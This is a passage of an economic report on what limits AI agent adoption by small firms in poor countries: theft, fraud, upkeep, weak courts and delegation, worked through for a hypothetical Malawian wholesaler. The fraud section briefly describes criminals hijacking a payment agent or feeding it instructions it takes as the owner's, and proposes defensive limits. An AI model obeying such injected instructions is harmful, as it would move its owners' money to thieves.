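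In the average low-income country, only 4.7 percent of firms named crime, theft and disorder as their biggest obstacle, compared with 30.4 percent for access to finance and 10.5 percent for electricity, according to the World Bank's *Afghanistan 2025 Country Profile* (2026). These answers probably understate the effect of theft on adoption, because each firm could choose only one obstacle and a firm that avoids buying anything worth stealing may suffer little crime. Still, they are a reason not to assume, without local evidence, that theft is the main obstacle.

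### Cables, batteries and diesel

South Africa keeps some of the best records of infrastructure theft. According to the World Bank, thieves took 120 kilometres of cable from the state freight railway in the 2017/18 fiscal year and more than 1,100 kilometres in 2022/23. The national power company, Eskom, reported 3,226 thefts of conductors, cables and related equipment in 2022. Neighbouring Botswana's power company counted more than 1,800 thefts between January and late August 2026 (Masendu, 2026, *Cable theft costs BPC millions*).

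The theft of mast batteries threatens an agent reached by phone even more directly. In 2019 the phone company Vodacom was losing 1,500 to 2,000 batteries a month in South Africa, according to TechCentral. Its rival Telkom lost at least 1,800 in six months of 2023, at an average cost of R250,000 each, or R450 million in all (Laurence, 2023, *Telkom hit by shocking levels of battery theft*).

Telkom's price per battery looks too high. Figures in *The State of the ICT Sector Report of South Africa* (2026), from the communications regulator ICASA, imply that operators paid about R17,000 per battery in the year to September 2023. Telkom's figure may be for a full set at each mast, or may include repairs. ICASA also reports that theft cost the operators that responded R201 million in the year to September 2025, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, while the cost of vandalism fell by a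 third to R141 million. Operators may have classified some incidents differently between the two years, so the 21 percent rise in the combined cost of theft and vandalism is a safer measure. That combined cost was 1.2 percent of what the industry invested.

Theft costs this large industry a small share of its budget, but everyone near a robbed site may lose service until it is restored. Restoring one Vodacom site can cost up to R100,000, according to Daily Investor's *Vodacom’s R100 million a year crime battle*. Another operator, MTN, reported that thefts spiked during long power cuts, when batteries are more valuable and dark sites are easier to rob. Malawi's long power cuts could encourage theft for the same reasons.

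In Nigeria, thieves took 152 generators and 504 batteries from telecom sites in 2025, according to Nairametrics' *Telecom theft surges as 656 generators, batteries stolen in 2025* (2026). Reported cable thefts more than doubled, from 147 in January and February 2025 to 311 in the same months of 2026, when there were also 222 diesel thefts. But the 81 generators and batteries stolen in those two months of 2026 were below the 2025 pace. Operators also report thefts of solar equipment, which the regulator's total of 656 generators and batteries doesn't include.

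Fibre-optic cable cuts damage Nigeria's networks more often than theft does. From January to November 2025, the regulator counted more than 27,000 cuts, many of them by construction crews, and over 4,000 thefts, according to Leadership. It also counted more than 27,000 cases of operators being unable to get access to their own sites. Better policing of theft would therefore prevent only some outages.

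### What operators changed

Vodacom switched from installing lead-acid batteries to lithium ones that can't be restarted without the supplier's code, TechCentral reports. This makes a stolen battery much less useful to a buyer, but it protects the mast only if thieves know that and leave the battery alone. Years later, Vodacom was still losing about R100 million a year to battery theft and vandalism.

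Tanner reports in *Telecom Namibia fights copper theft by leasing Demshi's fibre network* that Telecom Namibia is replacing copper with fibre in areas prone to theft. Glass fibre has almost no scrap value. Namibia also makes it a crime to possess telecom equipment that a person knows, or should suspect, is stolen. CRAN, the country's communications regulator, argues that the resale market can sustain theft.

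Nigeria made damaging telecom infrastructure a specific crime in 2024, but Nairametrics reports that theft has not fallen. The head of the operators' association has blamed some of the thefts on insiders, a black market for parts, and companies that don't fit fences or locks, according to Nairametrics' *NCC raises alarm as MTN, Airtel, others record over 1,100 fibre cuts* (2025). Tougher penalties probably do little to deter thieves who have inside access and buyers for the parts, and who are rarely caught.

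These cases suggest that equipment is safest where thieves can't reach it or sell it. A model in a distant data centre is out of reach. A laptop is easy to sell, but its owner can take it home at night. A solar panel is harder to protect because it has to stay outside in the sun, where anyone can see it.

### Robots and software

Robots are much more exposed to theft than software because they have to be where the physical work is. A robot that loads trucks can't work inside a locked steel cage. Even if its maker can disable it remotely, thieves can still sell its battery, motors and copper wire.

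Suppose the wholesaler replaced one of its loaders with a $10,000 robot, and a theft cost ten times as much as for the $1,000 machine. With a 10 percent annual chance of theft, the expected loss would be $600 a year. The loader's yearly pay, at the legal minimum, is about $900 at the official exchange rate and $315 at the black-market rate. At the black-market rate, theft alone would cost more than the worker, even without the robot's purchase price. Hiring a guard for the robot would cost as much as keeping the loader. In the United States, $600 is just over 1 percent of a clerical worker's annual pay.

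Trackers and cameras could make robots safer to own, and cheaper robots would reduce the loss from each theft. Mines, ports and large factories already have fences and guards, so one more machine adds little to their security costs. Robots are likely to reach these sites long before they reach small wholesalers. A global forecast that combines robots and software agents needs a larger downward correction for robots than for software agents in countries where theft is common and labour is cheap.

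### Fraud against accounts

Running an agent in a distant data centre protects the computer it runs on, but not the money the agent can access. Criminals often steal from mobile-money users by tricking them into sending a payment or revealing a PIN. In a SIM swap, a criminal takes over the victim's phone number and receives any security codes sent to it by text message.

Insiders and hackers can steal much larger sums. In 2011, employees of MTN Uganda reportedly took more than $3 million from an account that held mistaken and disputed transfers. In 2020, hackers broke into Pegasus Technologies, which connected Ugandan banks to mobile-money networks, and took a similar amount. Outlets can cheat customers on a smaller scale. In an experiment in Ghana, the economist Francis Annan found that overcharging fell by about 70 percent after customers learned the official fees and how to report violations.

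An agent that can make payments gives criminals another way to steal. They might take over its account, bribe an employee who controls it, or send it instructions that it treats as the owner's. A dishonest clerk can also steal, but a compromised agent can make dozens of payments overnight before anyone notices.

The possible loss depends mainly on how much the agent can spend. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each year that someone misuses the wholesaler's agent. If the agent has access to K30 million, the expected loss is K600,000 a year, half the cost of the subscription at the black-market exchange rate. If the owner limits payments to K500,000 a day and checks the account every two days, a thief can take at most K1 million and the expected loss falls to K20,000. The owner could reduce it further by allowing payments only to known suppliers.

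Whitehead (2026) argues for such limits in *Africa's AI Push Needs Authority Limits for Autonomous Agents*. The article cites an industry report in which 88 percent of African organisations were embedding agents in their operations. Only 10 percent of firms in the World Bank's six-country survey used agents or process automation, so the 88 percent figure probably describes large, technically advanced organisations.

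Criminals can use an agent to steal even if it can't make payments. If a criminal changed the account number in the wholesaler's payment reminders, customers who owe K16.7 million might start paying the criminal. The owner should store the payment details where the agent can't edit them, and tell customers never to accept a new account number by message.

### Digital records can also prevent theft

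Electronic payments remove some of the intermediaries who can take part of the money, and they leave a record that can be checked. The best evidence comes from India's rural employment programme, which pays people for manual work on public projects.

*Building State Capacity* (Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar, 2016) studied a switch to payments with fingerprint checks in Andhra Pradesh. In an experiment covering 19 million people, the government introduced the system earlier in randomly chosen areas. The researchers compared official payments with what workers said they had received. The share of money that went missing was about two-fifths lower in areas with the new system, even though the system handled only about half of payments there.

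A different reform in Bihar gave local officials money only after they had entered the details of the workers they owed, rather than in advance. *E-governance, Accountability, and Leakage in Public Programs* (Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues, 2020) found that spending fell by 24 percent with no fall in employment. The official database contained fewer fake households, and the officials' personal wealth fell by 10 percent. But workers waited longer for their pay.

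In Jharkhand, Muralidharan and colleagues found that fingerprint checks at shops selling subsidised food did not reduce theft on their own, and that people who had not previously registered an ID lost about 10 percent of their benefits. Theft fell sharply when the government later began using the transaction records to decide how much grain to send each shop, but families also received less food.

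Private firms can benefit too. *Cleaning House* (Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee, 2015) studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to flag suspicious transactions. Detected theft fell by 22 percent and revenue rose by about 7 percent. The extra revenue was far larger than the fall in detected theft, so staff probably also worked harder or stopped stealing in ways the software couldn't identify.

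An agent that matched every order to an invoice and a mobile-money payment would make it harder for the wholesaler's drivers to keep part of the cash. If staff take an assumed 1 percent of sales, the firm loses K4 million a year. Preventing a quarter of that would save K1 million, which would cover most of the agent's K1.2 million subscription at the black-market exchange rate. The agent would need to read the payment records but would not need permission to spend money, so the firm could get most of the protection with little of the fraud risk.

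An AI agent can keep stock records, but someone still has to count the stock. If the stock-keeper is stealing, they can enter false counts, so the owner will need to do surprise checks. Employees who profit from muddled paper records also have a reason to oppose an agent, and may say that it is unreliable.

### How to tell whether theft is the obstacle

The risk of theft adds to the expected cost of owning equipment, so it may be hard to tell whether a firm goes without equipment because it can't afford it or because it fears theft. These two kinds of firm should respond differently to a discount and to better security.

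| What to look for | Theft is the main obstacle | The price is the main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Response to a discount on equipment | Small | Large |
| Response to free space in a guarded building | Large | Small |
| Use of equipment that firms already own | Owners lock it away or use it only when they are present | Staff use it all day |
| Insurance | Insurers refuse to cover the equipment or charge far more for it | Insurers cover it on ordinary terms |
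| Agents reached by phone | Firms buy subscriptions but avoid equipment | Firms buy neither |

Owners who let an agent write invoices but make every payment themselves are probably worried about fraud, especially if they also wouldn't give a new clerk the payment PIN. If they don't use the agent even for invoices, the problem is more likely to be its price, its mistakes or the state of their records.

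If a wholesaler takes the office laptop home every evening because of burglars, an on-site server is a poor purchase even at half price. An agent on the firm's phones would still be worth considering, provided it can't spend the firm's money without approval.

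## Maintenance and the ability to keep agents working

An AI agent can stop working even without theft or a security breach. The wholesaler's agent would depend on programs that other companies keep changing, on staff keeping stock records accurate, and on the firm paying a monthly bill in a currency that is scarce in Malawi. Somebody has to manage these for as long as the firm uses the agent.

### What goes wrong after launch

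Suppose the agent works well for six months, and then the mobile-money operator changes the wording of its payment messages. The agent no longer recognises payments, so it sends reminders to shopkeepers who have already paid. Later the seller replaces the model behind the agent with a newer one. The new model is better on average, but it reads one customer's usual "2 sugar" as two packets when the customer means two bales.

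| What the agent needs | How it can fail | Who can fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Connections to other software | Another company changes its program, and payments or messages no longer get through | The seller |
| A model that is still in service | The replacement handles some orders differently | The seller, if the firm tests the new model and reports problems |
| Accurate records | Staff skip entries, and the agent sells stock that isn't there | The firm |
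| Checks on errors | Staff stop checking because the agent is usually right | The firm |
| Someone who notices failure | The clerk who understood the agent leaves | The firm |
| Money every month | The card payment fails for lack of dollars | The owner and the bank |

Many of these failures are hard to see because an agent with a broken connection still answers politely. The World Bank similarly warns that government AI systems may go on approving or classifying cases while their reliability declines. It also considers agents the most demanding kind of AI to run, because an organisation must decide in advance what the agent may do, how to record its actions and what happens when it fails.

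### How much earlier equipment stopped working

Hospitals' own inventories from 16 countries between 1986 and 2010 covered 112,040 devices. In the developing countries, 38 percent of devices were out of service, with national rates from under 1 percent in Costa Rica to 47 percent in Venezuela. That is lower than some claims about broken hospital equipment in poor countries, which go as high as 96 percent.

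Later surveys mostly found a smaller share of equipment out of order. *The availability and functionality of medical equipment* reports that about 26 percent of equipment didn't work in specialised hospitals in Ethiopia's Amhara region, with 14 percent in one hospital and 44 percent in another. These hospitals share a regional government and the same import rules, so the difference suggests that the individual organisation matters a good deal. *Need for Improvements in Medical Device Management in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* cites 37 percent in Uganda and, for hospitals without properly trained engineers, 14 percent in Nepal and 20 percent in Honduras.

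*Reliable electricity to advance quality health care in low-resource settings* still repeats the claim that only 10 to 30 percent of donated equipment ever becomes operational, and adds that donations make up as much as 70 percent of medical equipment in sub-Saharan Africa. If both figures were right, at least 49 percent of all equipment would be idle even with every purchased device working, a higher share than in any of the national inventories. But hospitals may never list a device that didn't work on arrival, so the inventories probably understate the problem.

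Rural water pumps have a similar record. *The need for a standard approach* estimates that 15 to 50 percent of water points are out of order at any one time and reports similar estimates since the 1970s. In Cameroon's Lake Chad region, 28 percent of hand-pumped boreholes were not working (*Mapping water sources and access to drinking water*). Simpler pumps seem to last better where repair is difficult. During a drought in Ethiopia, about 75 percent of hand pumps worked, compared with about 60 percent of motorised boreholes (*Comparative performance of rural water supplies during drought*).

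A single visit can't distinguish a pump awaiting repair from one its village has abandoned. *Longitudinal borehole functionality in 15 rural Ghanaian towns* followed 51 boreholes over three yearly visits. Two-thirds worked at every visit and only 6 percent worked at none, so about a quarter either broke down and later worked again, or worked at first and then failed.

One Laptop per Child in Peru is a closer comparison for AI agents, because people had to change how they worked to use the laptops. The government spent more than $200 million on the programme. MPR News' *Ambitious laptop program gets mixed grades* (2012) reported that software bugs went unfixed, that many rural teachers couldn't work out how to use the machines, and that most had no internet connection. The government also refused to replace stolen or badly damaged laptops. *Technology and Child Development* (Cristia, Ibarrarán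 and colleagues, 2012) found that some head teachers kept the laptops at school, perhaps for that reason, and that only about 40 percent of pupils took one home in a given week.

*Laptops in the Long Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025) followed 531 rural schools for ten years after the government randomly chose which would join the programme. Pupils in the chosen schools became better at using computers, but their academic results didn't improve significantly, and there was some evidence that fewer of them moved up a grade each year. A 2013 survey of 140 of the schools helps to explain why. According to the working-paper version (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2024, *Laptops in the Long-Run*), teachers in other schools reported using computers in class for 3.7 hours a week, while teachers in the programme reported only 0.8 hours more and had no better digital skills.

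These results don't show that poor maintenance caused the failure. The researchers blame weak support for teaching, and they counted the laptops that schools had, not how many worked. Some comparison schools also received laptops from 2011, which would make any benefit harder to detect. But the study shows that a government can give every pupil a laptop and change very little of what happens in class. A firm could similarly pay for an agent for years while its clerks kept using the stock book.

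### Why buyers neglect upkeep

Politicians get more credit for a new power station, clinic or AI system than for keeping an existing one working. An official who saves money by skipping maintenance has often moved to another job by the time something breaks. Donor projects also usually end before then, leaving the ministry to cover the running costs from its own budget.

In Ghana, some donors left medical devices behind after short missions without checking whether the hospital had the money or staff to run them, according to *A framework for the management of donated medical devices*. One laboratory technician said a chemistry analyser stood idle because nobody knew how to operate it, even though it had more capacity than the one in use.

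Funders also like results they can measure. A column in MedTech Intelligence argues that American agencies spend tens of millions of dollars on laboratories and operating theatres but neglect the technicians who would keep them running, partly because it is hard to show how much one technician improves patients' health. The column is credited to Engineering World Health, a charity that trains such technicians and so has an interest in the argument. The argument is still plausible, because technicians mainly prevent breakdowns, and prevented breakdowns are hard to measure.

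Changes of government make this worse. The official who ran Peru's laptop programme complained in Educational Technology Debate that politicians habitually stop whatever their predecessors started.

The World Bank describes this pattern in government technology. An agency writes its requirements, hires a large team of contractors, briefly tests the result and then underfunds its maintenance. The system deteriorates until the agency pays for a bigger replacement. This way of buying works especially badly for AI, because most of AI's costs come after launch. The bank recommends a small permanent team with a stable budget, and smaller contracts that the agency can move to another supplier.

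The bank also reports that experienced practitioners think most government systems could do 85 percent of what is needed for 10 percent of the usual cost, if agencies started small and kept improving them. This is a judgement by people who favour that approach, not a measurement. A better reason to start small is that the technology changes. Singapore set out to train its own language models for South-East Asian languages, then switched to adapting existing ones when better open models appeared. An agency that had signed a single large contract to build its own model would have found the switch much harder.

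Few poor governments are ready to run AI in this way. In the bank's 2026 survey, 80 percent of low- and lower-middle-income countries had either no way of evaluating their AI systems or only a basic one, such as usage statistics. None of the low-income governments in the survey had organisation-wide licences for generative AI. Malawi's Treasury recently allotted its energy sector less than 5 percent of what the sector needed, so there is reason to doubt a promise of stable funding for software.

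Private owners have less reason to neglect upkeep because they pay for both the purchase and any breakdown. But a donor that offered wholesalers a free year of an AI agent would recreate the problem. Many firms would accept and adoption would appear to jump, but only after the first bill, in month thirteen, would it be clear how many firms were willing to pay to keep the agent.

### What management contributes

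Keeping an agent working mostly takes routine work, such as counting the stock every week, recording errors and finding out why they happened. The best evidence on whether firms in poorer countries can learn such routines comes from India.

In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013) gave free management consulting to randomly chosen plants in large textile firms and compared them with other plants. The consultants encouraged practices such as recording defects, tracking stock and maintaining machines on a schedule. Productivity rose by 17 percent in the first year, and within three years the firms that received the help had opened more plants. An earlier version of the paper put the gain at 11 percent and also found that the plants began to use computers more.

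The increase in computer use is important for AI forecasts. The World Bank found that firms that adopt AI tend to be more productive and better managed, but that could be because rich firms have both good managers and money for software. In the Indian experiment, the researchers chose the plants at random, so better management itself probably led to more use of technology.

Good practices spread slowly, however. The firms had not adopted these practices earlier mainly because they lacked information about them. Competition hadn't driven out the badly managed firms, apparently because managers at the better ones lacked the time to expand. Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Do Management Interventions Last?*, returned nine years after the experiment and found that the plants had dropped about half of the new practices but were still well ahead of the comparison plants. Many practices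 had spread to other plants in the same firm, but few had spread to other firms. Two of the most common explanations for dropping practices were that managers had left and that directors lacked time.

The experiment covered only 17 firms, all far larger than the Lilongwe wholesaler, so the 17 percent gain may not carry over to a business that small, though the explanation for the lapses probably does. A textile mill can lose a practice when one manager leaves, so a firm with two clerks can easily lose all its practices the same way.

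The trial of an AI adviser for small businesses in Kenya tested a different ability, telling good AI output from bad. Over five months, 640 entrepreneurs received either a standard business guide or a WhatsApp adviser that ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports no detectable effect on average revenue or profit. But owners whose businesses were doing badly at the start did nearly 10 percent worse with the adviser, while those doing well may have gained more than 15 percent.

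If the two groups were equally large, those effects would average to a gain of 2.5 percent, which a trial of this size could easily miss. A forecaster who saw only the average would conclude that the adviser did almost nothing, when it may have helped some firms and harmed others.

The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice. Writing in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the researchers attributed the difference between the groups to the owners' judgement. That difference is more certain than the estimate for each group. Better models may have reduced the harm since then, because an owner who chooses badly does less damage when most of the advice is good. But an agent can turn a bad suggestion into a bad order before the owner has read it, so a weak manager would have fewer chances to avoid the mistake.

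### Upkeep from a distance

Optimists can reply that the firm needs few of these skills itself. The seller could watch the agent from abroad and repair it remotely, and AI could guide local staff through whatever is left. Water pumps offer some support for remote monitoring. The share of time that a machine works depends on how often it fails and how long each failure lasts:

share of time working = time between failures ÷ (time between failures + time to repair)

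*Ensemble machine learning and forecasting can achieve 99% uptime for rural handpumps* (Wilson, Coyle and Thomas, 2017) describes an earlier project that put sensors on pumps and sent out a mechanic when a pump went unused for unusually long. The project kept 91 percent of pumps working, compared with 56 percent under the usual system, in which villagers report faults. Its repairs typically came 21 days after a failure. The formula then implies that each pump ran for about 212 days between failures. If pumps under the usual system failed equally often, each failure there lasted about 167 days. Much of the gain could therefore have come from noticing failures and sending a mechanic sooner.

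The 99 percent in the paper's title is much weaker evidence. It comes from a simulation based on 42 Kenyan pumps and 24 failures, and the researchers' listed affiliations include the company that makes the sensors. The pumps were out of order on only about 3 percent of the days observed, so there was little room for improvement. Predicting failures was much harder than detecting them. If the software were set to catch three-quarters of cases, it would raise false alarms on about 1 percent of the other days when detecting failures and on 30 percent when predicting them.

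The same arithmetic applies to an agent. Suppose the wholesaler's agent works properly for 180 days between faults. If the seller finds and fixes each fault within two days, the agent works properly about 99 percent of the time. If each fault lasts two months because nobody notices it, the agent works properly only 75 percent of the time, and the firm bears the losses from the agent's mistakes the rest of the time.

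Unlike pump mechanics, software sellers can repair a connection for every customer at once. If adapting to the mobile-money operator's new messages costs $500, a wholesaler with a custom-made agent pays all of it, while 500 Malawian firms using the same product would pay $1 each. The wholesaler's owner should therefore prefer an ordinary product with many local customers to a cleverer one built for the firm. The seller may still break its promise to maintain the product.

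Physical equipment still needs people nearby to repair it. *The Impact of Rapid Handpump Repairs on Diarrhea Morbidity in Children* describes a repair service in Kwale, Kenya, in which two mechanics with motorbikes, tools and a stock of spare parts looked after 200 pumps. A sensor could show them which pump to visit, but they had to replace worn seals themselves.

The people who maintain equipment may not need much training. Malkin and Keane (2010), in *Evidence-based approach to the maintenance of laboratory and medical equipment*, studied 2,529 broken devices in 60 poorly resourced hospitals. Engineers and engineering students got 72 percent of them working again without imported spare parts. Repairing about two-thirds of the broken devices required only skills from a list of 107 basic ones. A quarter of the documented repairs involved installing the device properly or teaching someone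 to use it. An AI agent that could look at a photograph and explain the next step might well help a hospital porter or clerk with such jobs. But Malkin and Keane didn't test that, and the people doing the repairs in their study already had some engineering training.

In contrast, technicians in Honduras, Rwanda and Cambodia named access to spare parts, accessories and consumables as the largest barrier to repair, according to *Problems with systems of medical equipment provision* (Emmerling, Dahinten and Malkin, 2018), a survey of 3,421 devices. The two findings are partly compatible, because a local substitute may work where a technician would have ordered the official part, and because replacing consumables such as test strips isn't a repair. Still, guidance isn't enough when a repair requires a part that the hospital can't import.

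Emmerling and colleagues also found that service contracts made a clear difference only for complex devices, and that equipment on loan was the most likely to be working. A lender that still owns a machine has a reason to maintain it, though lenders may also supply newer machines and choose better hospitals. A monthly subscription gives the seller of an agent a similar reason to keep it working, because the seller loses income when the customer cancels.

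AI can also reduce the work of preparing records. The World Bank cites a study in which language models digitised large printed tables at one-fiftieth of the cost of outsourcing, with structural errors in 0.35 percent of tables instead of 61.4 percent. The wholesaler could probably use the same method to copy its stock book. But if the book lists 40 bags of sugar and the shelf holds 25, the agent will start with the wrong number. Large organisations have this problem too. *Evaluating a computerized maintenance management system in a low resource setting* reports that very few health ministries have an accurate list of the equipment they own.

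Remote maintenance should work well for connections and models, which the firm is least able to repair itself. It will help much less with stock counts, staff turnover and a lack of dollars. The evidence for this comes from pumps and medical devices, so trials of AI agents in small firms could give different results.

### What upkeep adds to the wholesaler's costs

The costs below are in addition to the 15 minutes of checking per task included in the earlier comparison. The hours and prices are assumptions, and staff time costs K1,322 an hour, as before.

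| Yearly upkeep | Basis | Kwacha |
|---|---|---|
| Extra stock counts and corrections | 2 hours a week | 137,500 |
| Testing the agent on 20 old orders | 2 hours a month | 31,700 |
| Retraining staff | 8 hours each for three people | 31,700 |
| Local technician | 4 visits at K50,000 | 200,000 |
| Help from the seller when something changes | $60 at the black-market rate | 300,000 |
| Total | | 700,900 |

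The total is more than half of the K1.2 million subscription. At the official exchange rate, the seller's help costs less in kwacha, so the total falls to about K506,000. The next table adds these amounts to the earlier monthly comparison.

| Dollars a month | Official rate | Black-market rate | Black-market rate, with errors costing K35,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks alone | 227 | 79 | 79 |
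| Agent, before upkeep | 197 | 160 | 82 |
| Upkeep | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| Agent, with upkeep | 221 | 172 | 94 |

At the official rate, upkeep reduces the owner's saving from $30 a month to $6, and a battery pack for power cuts would use up nearly all of the $6. Upkeep also makes the clerks clearly cheaper than the agent in the last column, where the two had cost almost the same. The agent could still be worth having if it brings in payments sooner or catches theft, but on these assumptions it doesn't pay for itself by saving staff time.

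Skipping the upkeep would cost the firm more than it saved. At the official rate, upkeep costs little more than $20 a month, the cost of one error. If neglect raised the added chance of an error from 2 to 4 percent, there would be six more errors a month, costing the firm $120.

### Early signs of a failing deployment

The owner can spot trouble well before the agent stops working altogether.

| Sign | Likely meaning |
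|---|---|
| Clerks keep a private paper record beside the agent's | They don't trust its stock figures |
| Customers ring to confirm orders that the agent has already accepted | They have had wrong deliveries |
| The log of corrections suddenly goes empty | Staff have probably stopped checking |
| The same error returns after someone fixed it | Nobody is looking for the cause |
| Only one employee knows how to contact the seller | The arrangement may end when that person leaves |
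| The subscription runs on a donor's card or a relative's abroad | Nobody has planned for the next bill |

An empty log may mean that the agent made no mistakes or that the staff missed them. To find out which, the owner can put a deliberate mistake in the agent's output once a month, such as an invoice for the wrong quantity, and see whether a clerk catches it before it reaches the customer.

A forecaster should ask how many firms still use an agent a year after they started, because the rate at which firms give up limits how far adoption can rise. If a share s of the firms without an agent start using one each year, and a share d of the firms with one stop, adoption settles at:

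long-run adoption = s ÷ (s + d)

If 5 percent of firms without an agent start using one each year and 10 percent of users stop, adoption levels off at 33 percent of firms. If 25 percent of users stop and the starting rate stays the same, it levels off at 17 percent. Sales figures and counts of new pilots would look healthy in both cases.

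## Contract enforcement and delegation

A firm with a well-maintained AI agent can still lose money when somebody breaks an agreement. The wholesaler in Lilongwe would rely on several agreements at once.

| Agreement with | How it can go wrong | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's seller | The agent makes costly mistakes | Cancel, or sue, usually in a foreign court |
| Customers | A shopkeeper takes goods on credit and doesn't pay | Refuse more credit, or sue |
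| Suppliers | A supplier sends the wrong goods and keeps the money | Buy elsewhere, or sue |
| The employee who supervises the agent | The employee approves orders without reading them | Warn or dismiss the employee |

Standard software terms commonly limit the seller's liability to what the customer paid over the previous year. At the assumed $20 a month, the limit is $240.

### What it costs to sue

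The World Bank's *Doing Business 2020* has the most detailed figures on Malawi's courts, based on data from May 2019. It describes a hypothetical dispute worth about K3.8 million in the commercial court in Blantyre, in which a buyer orders custom-made furniture and refuses to pay, complaining of poor quality. The seller sues and wins, and nobody appeals. The case takes 522 days, including 360 for the trial and judgment and 120 for enforcement. It costs 69.1 percent of the claim, including 50 percent for lawyers' fees.

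Malawi's court is slightly faster than the average in rich countries, but it costs three times as much relative to the claim, and waiting is expensive where interest rates are high. For a seller who is certain to win, each 100 kwacha of the claim is worth:

value today = 100 ÷ (1 + interest rate)^(days ÷ 365) − costs

The table assumes interest of 30 percent a year in Africa and 8 percent in rich countries, and that the seller pays the costs at the start.

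| Place | Days | Costs, % of claim | Value of a certain win, per 100 claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malawi | 522 | 69.1 | about 0 |
| Mozambique | 950 | 53.3 | −3 |
| Rwanda | 230 | 64.6 | 20 |
| Kenya | 465 | 41.8 | 30 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa, average | 655 | 41.6 | 21 |
| Rich countries (OECD), average | 590 | 21.5 | 67 |

A court may order the loser to pay some of the winner's costs, so the true values are probably somewhat higher. Malawi also has a small-claims procedure that lets people represent themselves. All else equal, a certain win there without a lawyer would be worth about 50.

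The World Bank stopped publishing *Doing Business* in September 2021, after reviews found irregular changes to data in the 2018 and 2020 editions. The known changes affected China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan, but not Malawi. An outside law firm reported that senior officials had pressed staff to improve China's position, but the most prominent of those officials denied it.

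The method was also weak because it relied on a few experts' estimates for one standard case in the largest city. *How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, 2015) compared the method's time estimates for licences, building permits and imports with what firms reported and found little relation between them, but it didn't test the court figures. For Malawi, at least, the court figures agree with those of the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, which estimates that a judgment takes up to twelve months in the commercial court and one to five years in the High Court's general division.

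The replacement, the World Bank's *B-READY 2025* (2025), covers 101 economies and scores laws separately from the services that put them into practice. Laws average 66 points out of 100 and public services 54, though services average only 39 in sub-Saharan Africa. In the first edition, which covered 50 economies, a business dispute took just over two years in court on average, with a range of 105 days to five years, according to MyJoyOnline's *Implementation gaps hinder business climate in 50 economies*. A dispute takes about 900 days in Ghana, four times as long as in neighbouring Côte d'Ivoire, according to NorvanReports' *Commercial Dispute Resolution in Ghana Takes 900 Days* (2025). Because countries in the same region can differ this much, a regional average is a poor substitute for a country's own figure.

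### Weak courts and customised goods

Weak courts do the most damage when a product is useful to only one buyer. If a workshop makes a part that fits only one customer's machine, the customer can demand a lower price once the part is made, because nobody else will buy it. A workshop that expects this will spend less on the part or refuse the order. A miller whose customer demands a lower price can sell the flour to someone else.

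Nunn (2007), in *Relationship-Specificity, Incomplete Contracts, and the Pattern of Trade*, tested whether this affects what countries export. He measured how much each industry depends on customised inputs:

contract intensity = sum over all inputs of (input's share of spending × share of that input with no exchange or published price)

Flour milling scores 0.02, rice milling 0.10 and car manufacturing 0.98. Countries with courts better than the median had 63 percent of their exports in high-scoring industries, compared with 40 percent for other countries. After allowing for countries' capital and skills, Nunn found that the quality of courts explained more of the pattern of trade than both combined. The effect was almost twice as large in industries that use many different inputs, where a firm can't easily avoid contracts by making everything itself.

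Causation could also run the other way, since countries that make complicated goods have more reason to improve their courts. Nunn addressed this by using the legal systems countries had inherited, often from colonial rulers, and found effects of about the same size. But courts explained only about 2 percent of the variation left after he removed country and industry averages. Bajo-Buenestado (2018) also argues that the result doesn't extend to all industries, because of the role of natural resources.

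If the same logic applies to software, firms in low-income countries are likely to buy mostly standard agents that they can cancel at any time. A developer who builds an agent for one wholesaler can't sell it to anyone else, and a wholesaler who pays in advance can't use an unfinished agent. The wholesaler itself trades mostly in standard goods, which it could resell after a mistake, so weak courts should harm it less than they would harm a furniture maker.

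### Trust and delegation

An owner who gives an AI agent control of orders is delegating, and firms differ widely in how much they delegate to people. For *The Organization of Firms Across Countries*, Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2012) surveyed almost 4,000 firms in 12 countries about who decides on investment, hiring, production and sales. Head offices in regions where people generally trusted each other left more of these decisions to plant managers. Firms in the United States and northern Europe delegated most, and those in southern Europe and Asia least. In a discussion-paper version, Bloom and colleagues attribute about half of the variation to trust.

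Their model explains how distrust keeps firms small. A plant manager handles a share F of the plant's problems and does what the boss would want in a share t of those cases. The boss handles the rest correctly, but spends time on them:

share of problems handled correctly = 1 − F × (1 − t)

plants one boss can run = 1 ÷ ((1 − F) × h)

Here h is the share of the boss's time that one plant would take if the manager handled no problems, and t is the share of delegated problems that managers handle correctly. If h is a tenth, a boss who delegates half the problems can run 20 plants, and one who delegates 80 percent can run 50. With 80 percent delegated, the boss and managers together handle 96 percent of problems correctly if t is 0.95, but only 76 percent if t is 0.7. A boss who distrusts managers therefore delegates less and runs fewer plants.

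High-trust regions might have other advantages, such as better schools, so the researchers compared foreign-owned plants in the same country. A Swedish company's plant in California would typically have more freedom than a French company's plant there, because trust is higher in Sweden. This makes it more likely that trust itself matters. However, none of the 12 countries was in Africa, and a factory manager has a much larger job than a shop clerk.

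### Will low trust speed up agents or slow them down?

The model ties an owner's trust in managers to the firm's location, but an AI agent's reliability depends mostly on its design. If a clerk might favour a cousin's shop or hide a missing sack, an agent that records every order could be the first assistant an owner feels able to trust. Agents would then spread faster where trust is scarce. A study of minibuses in Kenya provides some support for this. For *Monitoring in Small Firms* (2024), Erin Kelley, Gregory Lane and David Schönholzer put tracking devices in minibuses and gave randomly chosen owners access to the data. Those owners changed their agreements with drivers to encourage more effort and less risky driving, and their profits rose.

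Unlike a tracker, which only reports what happened, an AI agent that acts can make mistakes, and nobody may be answerable for them. Suppose a clerk gets 2.5 percent of tasks wrong and an agent 2 percent, each mistake costs $20, and the clerk recovers a quarter of each loss by staying late to fix the mistake. Mistakes then cost the owner 37.5 cents per task with the clerk and 40 cents with the agent, even though the agent is more accurate. Weak courts are a bigger problem with agents than with clerks, because an owner can dismiss a clerk or complain to the clerk's family without going to court, but neither works on a software company in California.

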